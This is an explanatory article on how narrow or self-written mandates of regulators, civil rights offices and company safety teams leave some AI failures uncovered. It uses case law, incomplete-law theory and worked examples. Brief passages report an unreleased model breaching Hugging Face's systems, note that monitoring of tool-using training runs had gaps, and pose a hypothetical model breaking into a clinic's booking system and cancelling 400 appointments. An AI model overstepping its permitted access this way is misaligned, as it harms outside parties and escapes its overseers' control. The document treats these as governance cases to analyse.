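# How the Legal Mandates of Oversight Bodies Leave Some AI Failures Without an Owner

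## What a mandate is and how it can exclude a harm

An oversight body is an office, board or team that checks how other people use power or technology and can step in when something goes wrong. Examples include privacy commissioners, product regulators, research ethics boards and the safety teams inside artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Each works under a mandate, or remit, which is the text that sets what the body may examine, decide and enforce. A regulator's mandate is usually a statute, while a company safety team's is usually a policy that the company wrote for itself.

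Legislatures are writing such texts quickly. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them. Many of these laws are narrow. State deepfake laws, for instance, mostly cover election material and sexual images made without consent. A fake video that ruins a baker's business is neither. The baker may be able to sue whoever made it, but every office the baker writes to may correctly reply that the matter is outside its powers. An uncovered harm is one that no existing body has the legal power to examine or act on.

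### Why an office cannot simply step in

A public body needs positive legal authority for everything it does, whereas individuals may do whatever the law does not prohibit. Sir John Laws, an English judge, stated this principle in a case discussed in Public Law for Everyone's *Muddled thinking in the Supreme Court on the “third source” of governmental authority* (2013). Lawyers call an act without such authority *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"). The UK's Government Legal Department, in *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), warns civil servants that any such act is unlawful. A body that oversteps its powers may face slow and costly litigation and then have to make its decision again, according to New Zealand's LAC, a committee that advises on drafting statutes.

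The leading American statement of the rule is in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1986), in which the U.S. Supreme Court decided whose method of writing off old telephone equipment should count when states set the price of local service. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted its method to override the states' methods, which it argued would frustrate a federal policy of competition. It lost because Congress had written into the Communications Act that nothing in the Act gave the FCC jurisdiction over service within a state. Justice Brennan wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it some, and that it may not confer power on itself.

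The Act also declared the purpose of providing rapid and efficient telephone service to the whole country, but the Court held that this purpose did not outweigh the clause on jurisdiction. The Court did not dismiss the telephone companies' concern about lost revenue, but it held that the Act barred both the FCC and the Court from giving them relief, and that only Congress could rewrite the Act. By the same reasoning, an AI statute's stated purpose of keeping the public safe does not by itself give a regulator anything to enforce.

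An office needs authority for the methods it uses as well as the subject it covers. In *City of Arlington v. FCC*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2013) held that Congress prescribes both an agency's power to act and how it is to act, and that an agency exceeds its powers when it departs from either.

Central government has an exception, and judges disagree about how far it reaches. The legal scholar Bruce Harris argues that a government needs no special power to do what any ordinary person may do, such as distribute information or sign contracts. Public Law for Everyone accepts this if the action breaks no law and interferes with nobody's rights. On that view, a minister could probably publish a warning about a dangerous chatbot without any AI statute, but could not enter the developer's premises or compel it to hand over records.

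### Closed lists

Some mandates are enumerated, meaning that they list a closed set of categories and the body may not act on anything outside it. Drafters cannot foresee every case, which is the starting point of the theory of incomplete law. Courts read such lists with the presumption that mentioning one thing implies excluding others (*expressio unius est exclusio alterius*). For example, if Congress names certain grounds for liability, a court may infer that there are no others, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Canons of Construction* (2025).

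The U.S. Supreme Court illustrated the idea with an example about a zoo, which the blog post *Interpretation of a statute* (2017) reproduces. A sign at the gate invites visitors to see the elephant, lion, hippo and giraffe. If someone adds a notice that the giraffe is sick, visitors will reasonably assume that the other three are well.

This is only a presumption, though, and the zoo example comes from a case in which it failed. In *NLRB v. SW General* (2017), the National Labor Relations Board argued that a restriction on acting officials mentioned only one subsection of a statute and so did not apply to people serving under two others. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because silence implies exclusion only when the circumstances support that inference. A list is more likely to count as a set of examples if it begins with "including" or ends with a general catch-all term, according to California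 Globe's *Canon of Statutory Construction*.

An agency can sometimes read an old word in its statute broadly enough to cover a new AI harm, but in the United States this has become riskier. Until 2024, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide the meaning themselves. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Court first named in 2022, an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress before it regulates a matter of great economic and political significance. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* points out that a statute on a fast-changing technology has to be somewhat open-ended to keep pace, but companies can challenge open-ended wording. Congress can reduce the risk by expressly giving the agency authority to interpret a term.

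### Mandates that a company writes for itself

A safety team inside a company has no such statute. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether its models are safe enough to develop and release. The version in force from April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concentrates on three "Tracked Categories" of capability and on risks of "severe harm". In the same revision, OpenAI stopped specifically evaluating its models' powers of persuasion, although recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI could remove the category by revising its own document, whereas a public regulator would have needed its legislature to amend its statute.

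Such a mandate can grow just as easily. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Management can also reorganize the people who do the work. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that same month that OpenAI had split its preparedness team among existing teams, but the company denies having disbanded it.

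The law limits this freedom by setting some minimum requirements. OpenAI (2026) publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets requirements in California and the European Union, and keeps the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Similarly, where no law on human research determines what a research ethics board reviews, the university or company decides.

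Internal bodies can still have strong powers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Few public offices have had that power over an AI model. The weakness of internal bodies is that the people they oversee may also control the terms of the oversight.

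### Five kinds of limit

A mandate can confine a body to a particular legal wrong. Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. If a benefits program wrongly rejected one claim in ten, at the same rate for every group, people would lose money they were owed without suffering discrimination.

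Other mandates depend on the kind of service or product. The Federal Power Commission could license hydroelectric plants, but in 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Chemehuevi Tribe of Indians v. Federal Power Commission* that it could not license six steam power plants that drew river water for cooling. The Court noted that Congress could have regulated those plants; the only question was whether it had. Similarly, a medical-device regulator can inspect software sold for diagnosing skin cancer, but a general chatbot that gives the same wrong advice about the same mole may not count as a device. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, met this kind of limit with the chatbot Grok.

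A mandate can exclude a harm by covering only listed uses of AI. Illinois, for example, has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring. It covers an employer that scores job applicants with a biased program but not a landlord who scores tenants with the same program, though older housing law may still apply to the landlord.

A mandate can also exclude harms by size, whether of the harm, the model or the company. A 2023 White House order on AI, since rescinded, applied a reporting rule to systems that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. AI Now Institute pointed out in 2024 that this threshold was just above the amount used to train the largest model then in use, so the rule covered no system in operation. Training computation is also only an indirect measure of danger. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that a rule based on computation won't cover smaller models if better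 algorithms let them do serious harm.

A mandate can also exclude a harm because the body's authority begins too late. The US Food and Drug Administration's control over medicines starts when a company wants to market a drug. AI companies run powerful models long before customers can use them, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with separate safeguards. The model that got into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased, so a regulator whose authority began at the point of sale would have had no product to inspect.

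Real mandates combine these limits. The Illinois law requires both a listed use (hiring) and a legal wrong (discrimination), and OpenAI's 2025 framework requires both a tracked capability and severe harm. A body can therefore act on a harm only if the harm falls within every limit in its mandate, but the harm is covered as long as at least one body can act on it.

### Reading off an uncovered harm

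A hypothetical country has five oversight offices. The Equality Office covers unlawful discrimination, and the Device Agency covers products sold for diagnosis or treatment. The Decisions Inspectorate covers automated decisions in hiring and lending, the Disaster Board covers single events that kill at least ten people, and the Market Authority covers AI products on sale. "Yes" means the office may at least investigate.

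| AI failure | Equality Office | Device Agency | Decisions Inspectorate | Disaster Board | Market Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring program on sale to employers unlawfully marks down applicants over 50 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A diagnostic program on sale misses one melanoma in five, equally in all groups | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A landlord's home-made program mixes up files and turns away 300 tenants at random | No | No | No | No | No |
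| An unreleased model, during a test, breaks into a clinic's booking system and cancels 400 appointments | No | No | No | No | No |

A harm is covered if its row contains at least one "yes". The missed melanomas are therefore covered, as is the age bias, which falls under three offices. No office covers the tenants or the clinic's patients. The columns help to show which words in the mandates exclude them. Adding "housing" to the Decisions Inspectorate's list would cover the tenants. To cover the clinic's patients, the Market Authority's power would have to begin before sale, or the Disaster Board would have to accept much smaller events.

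A table like this is reliable only if its list of offices is complete. In most real countries the police could probably investigate the intrusion into the clinic's computers, so a table that left them out would show a gap where there was none. Anyone who claims that no body covers a harm has to check every plausible one, which is tedious and easy to get wrong.

Each row should also describe a single harm, since one system can cause several. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of algorithmic pricing, where a company uses AI to charge customers different prices for the same product. The data collection may invade privacy, the prices may cost people money, and the price differences may correlate with race or religion. A privacy office could investigate the data collection and still have no power over the prices.

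### Missing power and unused power

A body may do nothing about an AI failure because it lacked the power to act, or because it had the power but lacked money, skill, evidence or will. Curl and Rozenshtein make a similar distinction when they write that a rule needs an agency with statutory authority, technical expertise and a budget. An investigator can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the mandate in force at the time had a provision that would have let the body open an inquiry or intervene. If it had none, the gap is in the mandate. Otherwise, the cause lies in the budget, the staff, the evidence or the people in charge, and rewriting the mandate is unlikely to help.

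The difference also matters to the person harmed. The Government Legal Department explains that officials can choose whether to use a power but must carry out a duty. British courts can review a public body's failure to act as well as its actions, so someone whom a regulator has wrongly ignored may have a case, but a court cannot give the regulator a power it lacks.

Some cases are hard to sort. A body may lack evidence because it has no authority to demand documents, so the underlying problem is a lack of power. An office's statement that it cannot act is weak proof that it lacks authority, since a cautious office may read its powers too narrowly. Even so, holding a narrow reading consistently can help persuade a court to accept it. In the 1975 power-plant case, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the Commission that it had no authority over steam plants, partly because the Commission had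 consistently held that view.

Inside a company, the two causes are hard to separate where management writes the mandate, because a missing power usually results from an earlier management decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that before August 2026 the company's monitoring concentrated on internal use of its frontier models and on its frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by reward), and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The monitoring staff may well have had no instruction to watch the rest, but the company had set that limit itself, and it widened the coverage within weeks of the Hugging Face breach.

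## Why lists are written and why they leave gaps

Drafters write closed lists into mandates because the lists are useful, not to leave a wrongly rejected tenant with no office to turn to. A legislature that gives up closed lists loses those benefits.

### The case for a list

Lawmakers write lists partly to give fair notice. People should be able to find out what the law forbids before the state punishes them for it, a principle lawyers call *nulla poena sine lege* ("no punishment without law"). *Incomplete Law* (Pistor and Xu, 2003) suggests that this principle explains why criminal codes name theft, embezzlement and damage to property as separate offenses. A general ban on harming other people's property would cover more, but nobody could be sure what it prohibited. The same reasoning applies to an AI regulator that can fine companies, but it is much weaker for an office that can only ask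 questions.

Lists also restrain officials. Jacobs, in *The Statutory Separation of Powers*, argues that when Congress divides authority among agencies, it creates checks and balances like those in the Constitution, and that these help keep policy stable and prevent any faction from dominating. A privacy office whose list covers only personal data, for example, cannot start censoring chatbots. But the right division is hard to work out in advance, and Jacobs warns that executive agencies may try to expand their authority.

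Legislators also have practical reasons for caution. Gersen explains in *Designing Agencies* (2011) that an agency often has different goals from the legislators who created it and generally knows more about its subject than they do. A list makes the agency easier to check, because legislators can count the hiring programs an office inspected last year more easily than they can measure whether it kept people reasonably safe. But the count can mislead them. An office that answers every listed complaint within 30 days will have an excellent record even if the complaints it turned away were more serious.

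A short list also helps an office become good at its job. A device agency that examines diagnostic software can hire doctors and statisticians and learn from one case to the next. If it also had to examine rent-setting programs and deepfakes, it would need other experts, probably on the same budget.

Lists and their gaps also have political causes. Legislators who disagree about regulating AI in general may still agree about AI in hiring, so they write a law about hiring. They may also want to claim credit, avoid blame or protect a policy from the next legislature. Gersen includes all three motives among the possible aims of agency design. An industry with good lobbyists can negotiate to be left off the list. A gap may therefore be part of the deal that got the law passed, in which case better drafting would not have closed it.

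### When it pays to decide in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or an official decides what a standard requires afterward. For example, "test every hiring program for errors once a year" is a rule, and "take reasonable care with hiring programs" is a standard.

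A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to do the research first, but less work to apply, because a standard leaves every company to guess what "reasonable care" means and every court to work it out again. The better choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule takes 2,000 hours to write and 10 hours to apply to each case, while a standard takes 200 hours to write and 70 to apply. The rule takes 1,800 more hours to write but saves 60 hours per case, so the totals are equal at 30 cases. For 1,000 cases, the rule takes 12,000 hours in total and the standard 70,200, while for five cases the rule takes 2,050 and the standard 550.

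In Kaplow's analysis, rules also make compliance more likely, because people can more easily find out what the law requires.

He also separates when a decision is made from how detailed it is. A rule can be simple or complicated, and so can a standard. Critics often complain that rules are underinclusive, meaning that they miss cases they should cover, but a longer and more expensive list would cover some of what a short one misses.

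This analysis supports listing common, familiar AI harms, such as errors in credit scoring. It gives less support to a closed mandate. A standard leaves a decision for someone to make later, but if a harm falls outside every closed list, no office has the power to make that decision. More research at the start would also not have helped with a harm that nobody had yet imagined.

### Why no statute can name every future harm

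The legal scholar Pistor and the economist Xu borrowed their central idea from economists' work on contracts. Two companies signing a contract cannot foresee everything that might go wrong between them, so every contract leaves something unsettled. A statute is even harder to write without gaps, because it applies to far more people, has to deal with more varied cases and usually lasts longer. Pistor and Xu call a law complete only if it unambiguously settles every future case, and they argue that no general law can do this.

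A legislature could fit the law more closely to each case by writing a separate law for each one. American states once did something similar, incorporating companies one at a time by special bill. As the bills and allegations of corruption multiplied, many states adopted general incorporation laws. Companies kept seeking special bills because these gave them advantages that the general law did not, and in 1897 Delaware amended its constitution to prohibit such bills. A law that treats everyone alike has to use general words, which will not fit every case.

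Technology makes the problem worse by creating things that a previously adequate definition does not cover. In the late nineteenth century, German law defined theft as taking an asset that belonged to someone else. When some people connected their homes to power lines without paying, the German Supreme Court acquitted them because it decided that electricity was not an "asset". It reasoned that judges who stretched the definition would be creating a new crime. The legislature added an offense of taking energy in 1900.

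English and American courts were more flexible, and asked whether a person could appropriate the thing in question. But an English appeal court later refused to extend the electricity cases to someone who had fraudulently used telephone lines. New York went further and created a broad offense of "theft of services", which covers unpaid bus rides as well as stolen power.

According to Pistor and Xu, a law can be incomplete in two ways. It may list specific actions and miss others that do similar harm, as the German theft law did. Or it may use open wording that leaves its limits unclear. Negligence law, for example, makes people liable for careless damage without listing the ways to cause it. An enumerated mandate has the first weakness, while a general duty has the second. When New York broadened its offense, it accepted more doubt about what counted as a crime in return for fewer gaps.

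Gaps in mandates can be harder to notice than gaps in criminal law. The German acquittals were public, and the legislature responded. But when an oversight office rejects a complaint at the jurisdiction screen, the first check on whether a case falls within its mandate, it may do no more than send the complainant a letter.

### Why waiting for a lawsuit under-deters

Economists usually reason that a penalty deters people if it is large enough and wrongdoers are likely enough to get caught. Pistor and Xu point out that this assumes the law clearly covers what the wrongdoers did. The threat is weaker when the law might not apply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company faces a fine of $1 million and a 50% chance that someone can prove what it did. Its expected fine is $500,000. If there is only a 20% chance that a court will rule that the law applies, the expected fine drops to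 $100,000. A company that stood to gain $300,000 would now find the risk worth taking.

Courts cannot easily correct this because, to stay neutral, they must wait for someone to bring a case. Victims who doubt that the law covers them may never sue. A court can sometimes order a company to stop before it does any damage, but only if someone requests the order.

A regulator can, on its own initiative, monitor an industry, open an investigation and halt an activity that looks dangerous. Pistor and Xu compare this with a police officer who stops a car being driven erratically. The driver may not have broken any rule yet, and only a court can convict, but the officer can test for alcohol and keep a drunk driver off the road.

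Their main historical example is fraud in the English stock market. Nineteenth-century courts applied ordinary tort law to company directors who misled investors, but were reluctant to hold directors liable for carelessness alone. Parliament made them liable for it in 1890. By then new kinds of fraud were appearing faster than judges or legislators could respond, and stock exchanges, and later state regulators, took over much of the work of policing fraud.

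According to Pistor and Xu, whether a gap needs a regulator depends on whether lawmakers can describe the harmful actions, how fast things change and how far the harm spreads. Regulators cost money, burden honest companies and sometimes block harmless actions or allow harmful ones, so adding one is not always worthwhile.

| Who fills the gaps | Conditions that favor this choice | Example |
|---|---|---|
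| Legislature | Lawmakers can describe the harmful actions, and making a rule after the event would be unfair | Theft of electricity in Germany |
| Courts | The actions vary too much to describe, the harm stays contained, and case law can keep up | Directors who betray their own shareholders |
| Regulator | Legislation is too slow, courts would act too late, the harm could spread widely, and officials can describe at least some of the actions | Financial markets |

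The hardest case is a harm that could spread widely but whose causes nobody can yet describe. Parts of AI fit this description, since developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Pistor and Xu suggest a form of amendment power that lets a regulator bring new activities under its control as evidence builds up. They acknowledge that an agency that both makes and enforces rules strains the division of powers. In the United States, the *Loper Bright* decision has since moved some of the power to fill gaps in statutes back to the courts.

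The theory also assumes that legislatures, courts and regulators all try to do what is best for society. Pistor and Xu set aside corruption, bad incentives and the possibility that an industry will capture its regulator. Real offices have budgets and reputations to protect, and may leave a problem alone even when they have power over it.

### When many offices could act and none does

The legal scholar William Buzbee calls one version of this the "regulatory commons". The problem arises when several regulators might have jurisdiction over a harm, none has the leading role, and their areas of responsibility do not match the harm's causes and effects. The name comes from the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another animal. In the regulatory version, regulators share the opportunity to regulate, and each has reasons to neglect it.

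If a companion chatbot encouraged teenagers to stop eating, a consumer office, a health agency, a communications regulator and an education authority could each examine part of the problem. Parents would not know which one to contact, so 400 complaints might be split evenly among the four, and each office would see a fairly small problem. Any office that acted would have to spend its own money and risk having another office undermine its work. If it did nothing, the public would be unlikely to blame it in particular. People also tend to prefer the status quo, which makes inaction easier.

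Buzbee offers this in reply to scholars who assume that governments mostly regulate too much. The two views are compatible, because his theory predicts a long period of neglect, then a widely reported disaster, then rules that may be very strict.

The teenagers' parents and the wrongly rejected tenants might receive similar letters, even though four offices could investigate the chatbot and none could investigate the landlord's program. A government could put one office in charge of the chatbot without creating any new power, but helping the tenants requires changing a mandate. Confusing the two problems can do harm, because giving a fifth office power over the chatbot might scatter the complaints even further.

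Gersen reports that the evidence is mixed on whether agencies try to expand, as lawyers often assume they do. An agency may want to read its powers narrowly so that it can keep firm control of its existing work and avoid subjects that would bring controversy or conflict with other agencies.

Gersen gives two American examples of what might be "under-reaching". The Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that it did. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco as a drug, then reversed its position. The Court ruled in 2000 that the FDA's original position was correct, and the agency had no power over tobacco until Congress granted it in 2009.

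Gersen notes that legislators may sometimes prefer to let an agency interpret the limits of its own jurisdiction, even if the agency is self-interested, because specifying every limit in advance takes a lot of work. But this would do little for people harmed by AI if the agency used that discretion to avoid work.

### How much overlapping mandates help

Mandates overlap when two or more bodies have power over the same matter, and they "underlap" when none does. *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (Gersen, 2006) uses both terms, and Weaver (2014) cites it on how governments divide decisions among institutions.

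Suppose a country has five oversight offices, each with a one-half chance of having power over any new kind of harm. These numbers are illustrative. If the mandates are independent, meaning that whether one office covers a harm has no bearing on whether the others do, the chance that all five miss it is (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, which is about 3%. If all five offices copied the same list, they cover or miss every harm together, so that chance rises to 50%.

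| Number of offices with power over a new harm | Independent mandates | Copied mandates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 50% |
| 1 | 15.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 15.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 50% |

In both columns, an average of 2.5 offices have power over a new harm. The country with copied mandates has as much legal authority as the other, but all of it covers the same half of the harms. A sixth office would halve the gap if its mandate were independent, but would not change it if it used the same list.

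Real mandates probably fall somewhere in between, since drafters read about the same scandals and borrow each other's definitions. If the five offices either all cover or all miss just one new harm in five, and are independent on the rest, the uncovered share rises from about 3% to 12.5%.

Overlap is common, but legislatures seldom plan it. *Duplicative Delegations*, a study of American statutes, found that Congress often gives the same authority to different agencies, usually by accident or as a side effect of some other aim. Accidental overlap does not guarantee good coverage, because several agencies may cover a familiar subject while none covers a new one.

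The calculation counts every harm equally, so a spoiled haircut booking counts as much as a death. It also assumes that an office with legal power over a harm will act on it. Buzbee's theory suggests that each office may do less when others could act. Suppose an office with sole power over a harm acts 80% of the time, each of two offices with power acts 40% of the time, and each of five acts 16% of the time, independently of the others. At least one office then acts on about 62% of new harms under independent mandates and 29% under copied ones. Independence still helps, but by much less than the coverage figures suggest.

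Giving every harm to exactly one office would do even better in this example, at 80%. To cover unforeseen harms this way, drafters would have to make one office responsible for whatever the lists leave out.

Overlap also causes problems that the numbers leave out. Companies may have to answer the same questions several times or follow conflicting instructions, and agencies may fight over who is in charge. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes how the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission ended up on opposite sides of a federal lawsuit over which of them had jurisdiction. The legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi treat overlapping and fragmented authority as a coordination problem, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal that discusses legal scholarship. Their approach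 differs from the usual one in administrative law, which is to study one agency at a time.

Separate mandates can also cause problems. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* examines the American system, in which banks could choose their regulator and so pick the weakest. The study attributes this problem to the regulators' separate authority, since a bank that chose one escaped the others, whereas policymakers blamed too much overlap. It argues that more overlap might have prevented this. For two other problems, it suggests that clearer divisions might have worked better than the weak coordination Congress required.

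## Offices defined by a legal wrong: privacy, discrimination and civil liberties

Many countries had offices for protecting rights long before people began complaining about AI. Data protection authorities enforce the rules on personal information, equality bodies deal with unfair treatment because of race, sex, disability and similar characteristics, and civil liberties offices check how officials use state powers. These offices have become overseers of AI almost by default, because they already have staff and legal powers. The UK's privacy regulator, for example, opened an inquiry into the chatbot Grok, and the EU AI Act gives fundamental-rights authorities a role. But an AI system can hurt people just by making errors, and inaccuracy alone is seldom one of the wrongs these offices cover.

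### From complaint to closed file

Suppose an immigration agency within the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses a program to read the expiry dates on 50,000 scanned work permits. The program misreads 6% of them, at the same rate for every nationality, and 3,000 people get letters wrongly telling them their permits have expired. One is a nurse, and her hospital suspends her without pay for two weeks. She complains to the department's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, a real office with a statutory mandate.

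Her trouble starts with the complaint form. *How to File a Complaint with the Office for Civil Rights*, an older set of instructions from the Department of Homeland Security, explains that the office reviews abuses of civil rights and civil liberties, and profiling by race, ethnicity or religion. It lists "abuse of authority" as one kind of complaint. The nurse knows that the date is wrong, but she doesn't know of any official who abused his authority, or of anyone who treated her differently because of where she was born. She may give up, or she may call the mistake discrimination because that is what the office handles.

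The complaint must also fall within the office's jurisdiction. The statute, published on GovInfo, requires the office to look into "complaints and information" that point to a possible abuse of civil rights or civil liberties, unless the department's Inspector General takes the case instead. A misread date is not obviously an abuse of either. A good lawyer could argue that DHS denied the nurse due process if it gave her no chance to correct the mistake before acting on it. That argument might bring her complaint within the office's jurisdiction, but the office would then be investigating her lack of a chance to reply. DHS could settle the matter by adding an appeal form while the program continued to misread 6% of permits.

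If she alleges discrimination, the investigator will ask for the program's error rates by nationality. The agency replies that the rate is 6% for every group, which fully answers the allegation. The same figures show that 3,000 letters were wrong, but that total isn't relevant to any legal question before the investigator. The investigator would also struggle to justify demanding the program's test results or the supplier's contract, because an office can usually insist only on material relevant to an investigation it has the power to conduct.

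The office can then make findings, and after some investigations it has written memos recommending changes, according to *DHS Removed 100 Civil Rights and Civil Liberties Records* by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government. The nurse's file would probably close with a finding that the evidence did not support a claim of discrimination. That finding would be correct, but it would not address whether the program works. The agency's press officer could still truthfully tell a reporter that the civil rights office had looked into the program and found no violation.

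The last step is the annual report to Congress, which must detail any allegations of the abuses listed in the statute, according to FindLaw's *6 U.S.C. § 345*. The department has no duty to include other complaints. Suppose 200 of the 3,000 people complain, and the office turns away 185 and opens files on the 15 who suspect ethnic bias. Congress would then read about 15 allegations of bias and none about misread dates. A legislator who relied on that record to draft the next AI bill would reasonably write another rule against bias and would have no reason to add one about accuracy.

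Such gaps are hard to find from complaint figures. POGO reports that 25% of the complaints the office received in the 2023 fiscal year led to investigations. The other 75% did not necessarily fall outside its mandate, since an office may also decline a complaint because it is vague, repeats an earlier one or is already before a court. Finding a gap would require a count, by subject, of the complaints the office rejected for lack of power, which the 25% figure does not provide.

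### Many errors and unequal errors

Equality bodies can act against inaccurate AI when its errors fall more heavily on one group. In many countries the law prohibits practices that put one group at a disadvantage without good reason, even if nobody intended it. An equality body can therefore challenge a program that had no data on anyone's race. But the legal test depends much more on the difference between groups than on the total number of people harmed. The invented figures below compare two programs that each assess 50,000 benefit claims.

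| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority group: 40,000 people | 6% wrongly rejected (2,400) | 2% wrongly rejected (800) |
| Minority group: 10,000 people | 6% wrongly rejected (600) | 4% wrongly rejected (400) |
| Total wrongly rejected | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Can an equality body act? | Probably not | Probably |

Program A harms two and a half times as many people as Program B, including more members of the minority group. The operator of Program B could end the discrimination case by making the program worse. If it wrongly rejected 4% of everybody, the groups would have equal error rates and 2,000 people would lose their benefits.

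Data protection authorities can do more about plain inaccuracy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organizations to keep personal data accurate, so a false record about a named person can itself be a breach. The Dutch authority relied partly on this requirement when it fined the country's Tax Administration €3.7 million over a secret blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Much of the information was wrong, and people wrongly listed often faced serious consequences, according to *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. The Tax Administration also had no legal basis for keeping the list and had not secured it properly. If the nurse lived in Europe, she could probably complain to a privacy regulator about her misread permit.

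This protection weakens when every fact in the file is right but the program produces a bad conclusion from them. A poor prediction that someone will default on a loan is not clearly a false statement about that person. The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, but the restriction may not apply if a human genuinely makes the final choice. A privacy regulator has no role when a program uses no personal data, as when it sends ambulances down a flooded road.

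### Two American offices after the cuts of 2025

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a narrower mandate than its name suggests. Congress created it after a recommendation by the 9/11 Commission. Its statute directs it to review what the executive branch does "to protect the Nation from terrorism" and to make sure the government balances those actions against privacy and civil liberties. It can therefore examine a face-recognition program that looks for terrorism suspects at airports. It would have no jurisdiction if a federal agency used the same software to detect benefits fraud, even if the agency made the same mistakes.

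The board has five members, and the Senate must confirm each one, as Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025) explains. It needs three members to conduct oversight business. Four were serving in January 2025, when the White House began dismissing the Democrats, and only the Republican Beth Williams kept her place, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). Two of the dismissed members sued. In May a federal judge ruled that President Trump had broken the law by firing them without cause and ordered their reinstatement, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025).

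In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit suspended the judge's order on July 1, so the fired members regained their seats only briefly, if at all. In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on the firing of a Federal Trade Commission member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The board's mandate did not change during the dispute. It still had the right powers to address a complaint about counterterrorism software, but too few members to use them.

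The DHS civil rights office has a broader remit. Its statute covers anyone affected by any of the department's programs and directs the office to oversee compliance with constitutional, statutory and policy requirements on civil rights and liberties. In March 2025 DHS told almost all of the office's staff that they would lose their jobs. It did the same at two other offices in the department, which dealt with immigration services and immigration detention. DHS said that the three "often function as internal adversaries that slow down operations", according to CBS News' *DHS gutting offices that offer civil rights and immigration liaison services*.

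After civil society groups sued, the department announced that it would keep all three offices open, according to *DHS Reverses Decision to Abolish Three Key Civil Rights Offices*, a statement by Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights, one of the groups. The offices reopened much smaller. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CIS Ombudsman, DHS Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, and Immigration Detention Ombudsman* collects the court filings and press reports. The civil rights office went from 147 full-time employees in January 2025 to about 40 people by March 2026. It had also dropped support for complaints in ten other languages, accepting them only in English through an online portal. It directly investigated 3% of the civil rights complaints it received, down from 20% in the past.

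Before the layoffs, managers told staff to stop opening investigations based on press reports and to consider only official complaints from the public, according to ProPublica. The statute refers to "complaints and information", so the office still had the legal power to start from a news story. That power is especially useful for AI errors, because a person who gets a wrong letter may not know that a program was involved or that 2,999 others got one too. A journalist is more likely to notice the pattern.

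The nurse would have done better at a neighboring office, the Citizenship and Immigration Services Ombudsman, which helped people resolve problems with the immigration agency. She would not have needed to show that anyone had violated her rights, so her harm was covered even though the civil rights office could do little about it. The Ombudsman's office used to have around 40 employees. In May 2025 DHS planned to staff it with a head, a deputy, five to seven full-time employees and someone to write reports.

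The detention ombudsman went from 118 employees to five. In May 2026 an internal email announced that the department was closing the office for lack of money, according to a HuffPost report summarized by the tracking project. The project notes that the law establishing the office was still in force and that Congress had not ordered the closure. A review of the statutes alone would therefore not have revealed this gap in the oversight of immigration detention.

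DHS also removed many of the civil rights office's investigative records from its website. POGO has republished about 100 of them, so researchers can still find out what the office examined, but they can't use the records to count the complaints it never took up.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance. During the 2010s, it wrongly treated thousands of them as fraudsters and pursued them for money that many could not pay. The data protection authority's investigation shows why the scandal is a standard example of a discriminatory algorithm, but some of the worst harm had little to do with data or discrimination.

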